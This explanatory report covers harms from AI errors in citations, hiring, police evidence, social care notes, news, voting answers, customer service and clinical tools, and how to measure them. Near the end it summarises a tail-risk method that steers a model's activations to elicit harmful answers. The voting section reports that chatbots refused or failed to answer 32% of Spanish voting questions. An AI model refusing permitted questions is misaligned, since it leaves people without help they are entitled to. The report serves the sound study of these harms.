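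Smaller counts of invented references also show an increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked possible cases by hand and confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a major computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

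Invented references also distort who gets credit. When an invented arXiv reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references, and was 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name. Credit for nonexistent work therefore tends to go to people who are already well known, and citation counts can influence hiring and promotion.

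### How invented references spread

Preprint sites and journals stop only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions get past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

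Other researchers may then copy a reference from the published paper without looking for the original. Google Scholar lists works it has found only in other papers' references, so someone who searches for an invented title can find an entry and conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues' method has this weakness, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. They would have accepted an invented title that enough papers had cited.

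An AI search tool may then retrieve the faulty paper and repeat its references, and developers may train later models on it. Asking a model whether a reference is real, as the lawyer in *Mata* did, is a poor check. The 13 models tested for *GhostCite* (2026) averaged 38% accuracy at this task, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Most invented references probably do little harm by themselves. A reader wastes a few minutes looking for the paper, and the claim it was cited for may still be true. The danger is greater in review articles, which summarise many studies and can influence the guidelines doctors follow. Topaz's team found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. A guideline that relied on a nonexistent trial could affect thousands of patients, but these audits only count invented references and don't trace any to an injury.

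Corrections are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. Even a retraction can take months. In September 2025, the journal PNAS published a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) explains that the commentary's authors had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the references, more than a dozen in all, could not be found in public databases. Readers had nine months to copy them before PNAS retracted the commentary in July 2026, citing both the references and an AI-generated figure that broke the journal's rules.

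Better models should reduce the number of new fake references. When Queen and Zou repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake, recent models rarely invented any. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, according to Topaz, so those published in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of mid-2025. The number of fake references in published papers could therefore keep rising for some time after the tools improve, and those already in print will stay there unless journals remove them.

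## How much harm do errors do in hiring, public services, news and customer service?

A rejected job applicant rarely sees the output behind the rejection, whereas a student can reread a wrong explanation and a litigant can look up a false citation. The employer is unlikely to discover the mistake either, because it never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, though it finds out within months if it has hired the wrong person.

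### Small biases in hiring

Like Karvonen and Marks, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested for bias with matching applications. It covered 14 models, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and in 2026 the gap had disappeared. The older GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap.

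With a gap of 2.12 percentage points, about 2,120 fewer Black applicants than equally qualified white applicants would get through for every 100,000 in each group. Each of those 2,120 would receive an ordinary rejection. An employer that interviews a quarter of its applicants would need about 6,400 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in its own records, and that assumes the two groups are equally qualified. A recruiter who reviews the recommendations may not correct the bias, since people tend to follow biased advice.

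The wording of a job advert can also affect how models score applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Adverts that stressed assertiveness lowered women's scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered non-white applicants' scores much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. But the prompts labelled each applicant's group, and in a follow-up experiment, that label turned out to be the main cause. Few real applications contain such a label, so the effects are probably smaller in practice. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can affect its result about as much as demographic bias does.

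Human recruiters are biased as well. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses as a comparison a field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which large American employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones. That is almost the same gap as the 2023 model's. However, some employers were much more biased than others, so someone turned down by a biased company could apply to a fairer one. This is harder if the companies all use the same model.

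### When many employers make the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same whether the employers err independently or share a model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, but they fall on different numbers of people:

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
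|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with no wrongful rejection | About 349 | 900 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten | Practically none | 100 |

If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is one in 10 billion. If they share a model, the chance can be as high as one in ten, though it will usually be lower because employers have different requirements and write different prompts.

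Most people can cope with one wrongful rejection in ten applications, but ten in ten can leave someone unemployed for months. The harm from each error therefore depends on whether the other employers also reject the applicant. An employer that audits only its own tool would find a 10% error rate in both columns.

Employers can make correlated errors even if they use different models. Bone and colleagues had ten open models from different companies choose between two fictitious applicants for the same job. The study covered 76 occupations and varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. It counted an applicant as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other person more than half the time. If the models' preferences had been independent and evenly split, this would have happened to about 1% of applicants.

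Base models, which have only been through pretraining, excluded 5.6% of applicants, while the finished versions, which have also been through post-training, excluded 17.3%. Post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35.

Most of the overall rise occurred because the models agreed more about qualifications, which is partly what employers want. All ten models also saw the same two applicants, so a weaker applicant could lose to the same rival every time, whereas in a real search they would face different rivals at each company. The 17.3% therefore doesn't estimate how many workers AI would shut out of the labour market. The age gap is more worrying, because the applicants' qualifications were the same whichever graduation year the researchers gave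 them.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4 million real applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics that scored applicants on how they played online games. The software was not generative AI, but the study shows what can happen when many employers buy from one supplier.

The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each application independently had that chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02% of people who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The rates were still higher than expected after the researchers accounted for some positions being more selective than others.

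Bommasani and colleagues compare these results with the applications that Kline's team sent to 108 companies, where total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. They suggest that the extra rejections may come from relying on one supplier. But Kline's fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which would make employers agree more even without shared software.

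The researchers had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models. Each received recommendations from at least 52 models, so none was unemployable by the software's own standards. To reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. People in the data had applied to an average of 1.24 positions.

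An overall average also hid racial gaps. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually look more closely when this ratio falls below 0.8, so the supplier seemed to pass. But when the researchers checked each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions, and those positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants.

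Buying from a different supplier only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a labour market in which companies screened résumés with the same model or with different ones. According to Bone and colleagues, the study found that some people were rejected by every model even when the models were different.

### An invented football match in a police report

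In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group acted on advice from West Midlands Police, according to The Independent's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs*. Such bans are unusual. After disorder at the 2008 UEFA Cup final in Manchester led to 39 arrests and injured 39 police officers, Rangers supporters could still travel to their club's next match in the city two years later, according to evidence published by UK Parliament.

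The police had supported their advice by citing an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. In January 2026, he wrote to MPs that the error had come from Microsoft's Copilot. Commsrisk quotes his letter and a report by the chief inspector of constabulary, in which an interviewee called the match "an AI hallucination".

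Anyone could have checked this claim in minutes by looking up the two clubs' past results, but people are less likely to check a claim that supports what they already want to do. LBC reported that a committee of MPs concluded the force had shown "confirmation bias" and failed to carry out "even basic due diligence".

The claim became more persuasive as it moved from one document to another. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer knows where it came from, but someone who reads the same sentence in a police report has good reason to think an officer has checked it. This raises the expected harm because someone is more likely to act on the error.

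Nobody can say how much the invented match contributed to the ban, and the group might well have banned the supporters without it. The police also relied on an account in which Maccabi supporters were the perpetrators of violence at a 2024 match in Amsterdam. According to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026), they attributed this account to the Dutch police, who strongly dispute it. The MPs later saw evidence that Copilot had led to more of the inaccurate claims, as Harris (2026) reports in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*. They also thought that local councillors had too much opportunity to influence the decision.

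The correction came two months after the game, too late to help the supporters. Guildford lost his job over the affair. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) wrote to the committee about its investigation of him and other officers and staff.

### AI notes in social care

Errors in an ordinary case file attract much less attention. Many British social workers now use AI tools that transcribe their conversations with families and draft notes from them. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, describes research on these tools by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where she works. She thinks the tools could give social workers much more time with people, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the notes properly.

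BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the institute found a risk of bias and of invented content that could misrepresent people, and warned that inaccurate records could affect decisions about them. Suppose a mother tells a social worker that her father drank every evening, but the AI draft records that the mother drinks every evening. The social worker, who has four more visits to write up, approves it. Six months later, a colleague who has never met the family reads the file before deciding whether the children are safe at home. The colleague has no reason to doubt the note, and the mother may not know that it exists.

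A biased summary can do similar damage even if it contains no false statements. It might describe one family's argument as "a disagreement" and a similar argument in another family as "an aggressive outburst". When emergency records described the same facts in stigmatising language, models were more likely to prioritise the wrong patient, and a human reader could be influenced in the same way.

The social worker who was in the room is the best person to catch these errors, but only while they still remember the conversation clearly. The institute called councils' current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. It also found that employers and policymakers were leaving frontline workers to manage the risks alone, even though those workers could face professional or legal consequences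 for a bad note.

### News answers

A false detail in a news answer usually does much less harm to the person who reads it, but it can reach far more people. The largest international test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions in 14 languages.

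MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Because the 45% includes sourcing problems, it is not the share of answers that were false. The assistants have also changed a lot since 2025.

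If 10 million people each ask an assistant one question about the news and 20% of the answers contain an invented or outdated detail, 2 million people get a faulty answer. Most of them will lose nothing, because they will forget the detail or never act on it. But mistakes in chatbot answers are harder to correct than mistakes in a newspaper, which can print a correction for the same readers. A chatbot's answers are private and vary from user to user, so usually nobody knows who needs the correction.

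False attributions also harm news organisations. If an assistant wrongly attributes a claim to the BBC, readers may blame the BBC for the error. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that the EBU's media director, Jean Philip De Tender, fears a wider loss of trust that could discourage people from taking part in democracy. This is plausible, but the study tested the assistants' answers and did not measure whether readers lost trust.

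### Voting answers

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that American election rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. This makes questions about how to vote harder than they look, because an answer that is right for one voter can be wrong for someone in the next county.

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search results. The nonprofit took its questions from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. Its October results for questions about voting logistics separate errors from potential harm:

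| | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| Cost someone their vote | Unknown |

About a third of Claude's answers to these questions contained wrong or outdated facts, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Across all topics, Innovating for the Public Good attributed three quarters of the clear errors to Claude and Copilot.

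A wrong voter registration deadline can be harmless or can keep someone from voting, depending on whether the date is too early or too late and when the voter asks. Suppose registration closes on 5 October. Someone who reads 4 October registers a day early and loses nothing, but someone who reads 6 October and waits until then misses the deadline. If that person had asked in August, a poster or a letter from the county might have corrected the mistake in time. In a state that allows registration on election day, they can still register and vote.

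Few of these errors would change an election by themselves. If a million people each asked one question about voting logistics, 59,000 of them (5.9%) would get an answer that could mislead them. If one in 100 of those people lost their vote as a result, 590 votes would be lost. Spread across the country, those votes would probably not affect any result, though each person would still have lost a right. But if a model had the wrong rule for a single county, the errors would be concentrated there, and 590 votes can decide a local race.

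Refusing to answer reduces false statements but can leave voters without help. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A refusal does more harm to people who can't easily find and read the official rules themselves.

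Other tests have produced different error rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The States United Democracy Center was more positive about accuracy but found gaps, such as answers that did not direct voters to official sources. These results aren't directly comparable, because some tests count an incomplete answer as a failure and others don't.

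AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) suggested that many partly correct answers could frustrate people until they give up on voting. That harm would be very hard to measure, because no single answer would have caused it.

### Customer service

Most customer service errors do little harm because the company can fix them with money. If a chatbot gives the wrong delivery date or says that a cable fits a phone when it doesn't, the customer complains and gets a refund. Unlike a rejected job applicant, the customer soon notices the problem and knows whom to contact.

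Errors do more harm when the customer relies on the answer to make another decision, as the passenger who bought a full-fare Air Canada ticket did. The airline could repay the difference in price in that case. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that they don't need a visa, and they miss their sister's wedding because the airline refuses to let them board, a refund can't make up for the loss.

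A few serious errors can account for much of the total harm. Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million conversations and gets 2% of them wrong. Of the 20,000 errors, the company corrects 19,980 with a $10 refund each, and in the other 20 the customer relies on the answer and loses $5,000. The small errors cost about $200,000 and the large ones $100,000, so 0.1% of the errors cause a third of the loss. The company will see the refunds in its accounts, but it may never hear about the larger losses if those customers don't complain.

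A company can't always tell from a customer's question how much harm a wrong answer would do. Two guests might ask a hotel's chatbot whether the building has a lift, and both might be wrongly told that it does. One has to carry a suitcase up the stairs, while the other arrives at midnight in a wheelchair and can't reach the room. The hotel could reduce this risk by having the chatbot ask whether guests need step-free access and having staff confirm the answer for those who do.

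## How is the harm measured for a particular use?

The hotel has to study its own use of the chatbot to measure how much harm it might do, because a general benchmark has no questions about that building and no information about the guests who ask them. The usual order is to define the use, list the ways the system can fail, rate how likely and how serious each failure is, test the system on realistic cases, try it on a small scale, and keep checking after launch. The first steps rest mostly on judgment, which is gradually replaced by data from the later ones.

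### Defining the use and listing the failures

"An AI tool for doctors" is too vague to assess. A usable definition might say that the tool drafts notes of a GP's consultations with adult patients, and that the GP reads and signs each note before it enters the record. If the practice later sends the same drafts straight to patients, that is a new use with different readers and one fewer check, so it needs its own assessment.

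The definition should also describe the people the output affects. Advice to skip breakfast is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who has just injected insulin, so a rater who sees only the advice can't judge how harmful it is.

The team then lists the hazards, which might include a draft note that leaves out a penicillin allergy, wrongly records a reported symptom as absent, or ends up in another patient's record. For each hazard, the team traces the steps that could lead to an injury. If the note omits the allergy, the GP might sign it, a colleague might prescribe penicillin months later, and the patient might have a severe reaction. Writing out these steps shows where a check could prevent the injury, such as a pharmacist asking about allergies. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, similarly separates the chance that a hazardous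 situation arises from the chance that it then causes harm. In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires makers of health software to keep a hazard log, and a companion standard covers the organisations that deploy the software.

### Rating hazards with a risk matrix

Safety teams often rate each hazard with a risk matrix, which turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a score. This one is typical of those used with DCB0129:

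| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 4 or 5 means the manufacturer must reduce the risk. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI-written clinical notes. Its version classes one death as "major" and several deaths as "catastrophic". It also defines the likelihood categories numerically, with "very low" below 1%, "low" up to 10%, "medium" up to 60% and "high" up to 90%.

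A matrix is a quick way to sort a long list of hazards, but its categories are ordinal, so they show that one level is higher than another without showing by how much. Some organisations still number the categories from 1 to 5 and multiply likelihood by severity. A very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) then gets the same score as a near-certain inconvenience (5 × 1), although nobody has shown that the two are equally bad.

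Looking up the score in a table avoids the multiplication but can still rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a considerable harm counts as 100 units and a significant harm as 10. A considerable harm with a 9% chance then has a higher expected value than a significant harm with a 61% chance (9 units against 6.1), but it scores 2 while the significant harm scores 3.

The scores also depend on how finely the team divides the list of hazards. A considerable hazard with a 12% chance scores 3, but if the team splits it into two narrower hazards with a 6% chance each, both score 2 and the risk seems to have fallen.

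The wide categories in a risk matrix hide differences that matter at scale. In a health service that writes a million notes a year, an error that affects 0.9% of notes happens 9,000 times a year and one that affects 0.0001% happens once, but both are rated "very low". A team can avoid much of this problem by writing its estimate and the uncertainty beside each score, for example "0.3% to 2% of notes", and using the matrix only to decide what to look at first.

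### A test of AI-written clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells note-writing software. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 mock consultations, mostly to compare different instructions for GPT-4. The model started from written transcripts, so the experiments didn't cover speech recognition mistakes.

Fifty doctors labelled the errors, with two assigned to each note. They compared every sentence in the note with the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They labelled a transcript sentence an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

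| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. The two percentages in the second row are hard to compare because one is a share of note sentences and the other a share of transcript sentences. Counting errors per note, as in the last row (calculated from the paper's totals), is more useful to a GP, who signs whole notes. With about 29 sentences in a note, a hallucination rate of 1.47% means one hallucination for every two or three notes.

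The type of error also affects the harm. Of the hallucinations, 43% were invented facts and 30% were negations of clinically relevant facts. A negation is particularly dangerous because a later reader of the note who sees "no chest pain" has no reason to ask about it again.

These totals don't describe any one product, since they mix good instructions with bad ones. The comparison between versions is more informative:

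| Version (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured instructions | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Extracting a list of facts first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Structured instructions, revised | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed output format, revised | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Extracting the facts first produced six times as many major hallucinations, even though it seems like a sensible precaution. A deployer therefore needs to repeat the test after any change, including one meant to make the tool safer.

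With so few notes, some of the improvements could be luck. If the original and revised instructions were equally good and the errors independent, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about 38% of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is more convincing, since a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

The paper's claim that the best versions beat human note-takers is weaker than it looks, because it compares the AI's major errors with an earlier finding that didn't grade errors by their effect on patients. That finding was one error and four omissions per human-written note. With the revised structured instructions, the AI left out 3.4 items per note when minor omissions are included, not far below the four in human-written notes. In the researchers' own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer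 omissions.

The likelihood ratings describe only how often an error appeared in a draft. To estimate harm, a practice would also have to measure how many errors its GPs miss when reviewing drafts, for instance by planting some.

### Weighting bias tests by harm

Severity ratings can also feed into a single score for comparing models. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, did this for bias. They tested eight models on 12 datasets and gave each dataset a weight according to its domain:

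- 3 for medicine, law, recruitment and mental health
- 2 for education, recommendations and translation
- 1 for news summaries and general chatbots

They chose the weights by asking how reversible the harm is, whether it affects vulnerable people, and whether it is immediate or builds up over time. The final score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

HALF = 100 × Σ(weight × fairness score) / Σ(weight)

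Mekky and colleagues report that the weights change the ranking of the models substantially. Their published results include an "unweighted" score, which should be the plain average of the 12 fairness scores. It isn't, as the middle column below shows:

| Model | Published "unweighted" score | Plain average of the 12 scores | Published weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
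| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| LLaMA 8B | 38.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 36.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA 1B | 22.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 |

Claude 4's unweighted score can't be an ordinary average of these results, because only two of its 12 scores are as high as 0.76. Averaging by domain instead of by dataset doesn't explain it either, since that gives about 59. The appendix describes how the researchers calculated each fairness score and chose the weights, but gives no other method for the unweighted column. GPT-4.1's rank by weighted score is also inconsistent, fourth in the text but fifth in the results table.

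Compared with the plain averages, the weighted averages change the ranking only by swapping two pairs of adjacent models, o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and LLaMA 1B with LLaMA 8B. GPT-4.1's fall from second place, the paper's main example, does not appear in this comparison. Weighting has little effect partly because half of the datasets are in the severe group, which therefore makes up 50% of the plain average and 67% of the weighted one.

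The fairness scores also have limits. Each score is relative to the other seven models, so Claude 4's would fall if the researchers replaced the LLaMA models with fairer ones, even if Claude 4's behavior didn't change. A model can also score well by being equally bad for everyone. On the legal test, LLaMA 3B scored 0.78 for fairness and GPT-4.1 scored 0.33, although LLaMA 3B was far less accurate for every group.

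An employer would learn more from the raw recruitment result than from a HALF score, because the raw result is the percentage of decisions reversed. Adding a phrase about the applicant's gender and ethnicity reversed 9.1% of Claude 4's decisions and 37% of LLaMA 1B's. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so an employer today would have to repeat the test.

### Who should choose the weights

The ranking can depend on how steep the weights are. Applying the steeper weights of 24, 8 and 1 from NOHARM, the test of medical advice, to HALF's three groups would put o4-mini first with 61.7, ahead of Claude 4 with 60.0. Further testing couldn't settle which weights are right, because the choice depends on how bad people think each harm is.

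Mekky and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that hospitals, schools and regulators set their own weights. But a deployer usually gains from using the tool, while someone else may be harmed. A provider has even more reason to prefer weights that make its product look good.

Experts are best placed to predict what an error would lead to, but the people who would live with that outcome should have a say in how bad it is. A surgeon can estimate how often an operation damages a patient's voice, but a singer and an accountant may reasonably disagree about how much that matters. For a hiring tool, this means asking job applicants as well as the personnel department how bad an error would be.

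Fixing the weights before anyone sees the results also helps, as does publishing the ranking under several other plausible sets of weights. If the same model ranks first every time, the disagreement about weights doesn't affect the decision.

Some of HALF's weights rest on factual assumptions that a deployer can check. The paper rates general chatbots as mild partly because users "generally understand chatbot limitations", but the bromism case is a reason to doubt that they do.

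### What a test without errors shows

One version of the note-writing tool made no major omissions in 25 notes. That is encouraging, but a tool with a fairly high error rate could easily get through such a short test. If the true rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

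r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

| Cases tested, with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 11.3% limit for the 25 notes falls in the "medium" category used by Asgari and colleagues. A sample that small cannot show that a risk is "very low", because that would take about 300 notes without an error.

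The rule applies only if the cases are independent and resemble the ones the tool will meet. Sixteen versions of the same asthma attack, as in the ChatGPT Health test, provide little more evidence than one case. The limit rises if the testers find an error, and one error in 100 cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.7%.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimated error rate. If they notice only half of the errors, finding none in 100 cases shows only that the rate is below about 6%.

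### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

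If the doctors find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the serious error rate could still be 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be 0.6%, or 600 errors for every 100,000 patients. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the harm the errors cause. A patient whose skin becomes irritated can stop using a cream, and the short list keeps the AI from prescribing anything more dangerous. For a drug that could cause organ damage, 100 or even 500 patients would be far too few.

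A hundred patients is enough to detect common problems. If doctors had to change 10 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, and Nolla would know that the system wasn't ready. The pilot provides much less information about rare problems and small groups. If only 20 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, for example, the error rate for patients with dark skin could be as high as 14% even if the pilot found no errors among those 20.

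The weekly sample, by contrast, is meant to catch changes after launch. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 2% and a doctor checks 20 decisions a week. The first week's sample has only a 33% chance of containing an error, and it takes five weeks of samples to raise that chance to 87%. A larger sample right after each update would find the problem sooner.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out the state's side of the arrangement. The 12-month agreement requires Nolla to have an effective plan for monitoring known and potential risks, and provides for reports to the state and statistical checks by outside auditors.

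Doctors review more patients in an earlier Utah pilot, where an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, they check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. However, the system can renew nearly 200 medications, so the first 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and doctors could easily miss a mistake that affects only one drug.

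Members of Utah's medical board were concerned that the system would authorise refills without the necessary oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) points to the first stage, in which a doctor approves every renewal. This review protects the first patients, but the members' concern applies mainly to the later stages, when protection depends on what the first stage could detect.

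### Estimating rare failures

Checking 30,000 cases by hand is too expensive for most deployers. A cheaper approach is to test more of the cases where serious errors are likely, then weight each group's error rate by its share of actual use. Suppose 2% of the questions to a pharmacy chatbot are about children's doses. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about 20 of them. The pharmacy could instead test 500 questions about children's doses and 500 other questions. If it found 10 errors in the first group (2%) and one in the second (0.2%), the overall error rate would be 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.24%. The pharmacy would also have a much better estimate of the error rate for children's doses, because it would have tested 500 of those questions instead of about 20.

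A second approach accounts for the model's randomness, since the same question can get a good answer thousands of times and then a bad one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

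To avoid making so many attempts, the researchers shifted each model's internal activations in a chosen direction, creating a copy that misbehaves more often. They then sampled answers from the copy and used a technique called importance sampling, which weights each bad answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Good answers count as zero, and the average over all the samples gives the original model's failure rate.

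As a simplified example, suppose the original model gives a particular bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives it once in five. In 500 attempts, the original would probably never give it. The copy would give it about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001, which is the original model's correct rate.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for hallucinations, but they tested this on only 20 questions, which were designed to elicit made-up answers.

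The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised that chance to 19%. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to trick the model. A deployer that tests only one wording of each request could therefore miss a serious weakness.

The researchers also used the estimates to predict the worst case among questions they hadn't tested. If a share q of questions has a failure probability above some level, the chance that n questions include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this chance is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers had split 25 paraphrases of each request at random between the test set and the "unseen" set. The unseen questions were therefore mostly new wordings of requests already in the test set, and predictions for a new topic could be much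 worse.

Importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so a hospital or shop that rents a commercial model would have to ask the provider to do it. The method also relies on another AI model to detect bad answers. Detecting insults this way is feasible, but the second model can't detect a wrong drug dose if it lacks accurate dosing information.

### Incident reports

Once a system is in use, reports from staff and the public can reveal failures that are missing from the hazard log. Few safety teams would have thought of a user eating sodium bromide, for example. After such a report, the team can add the hazard to the log, write test cases for it and look for similar failures.

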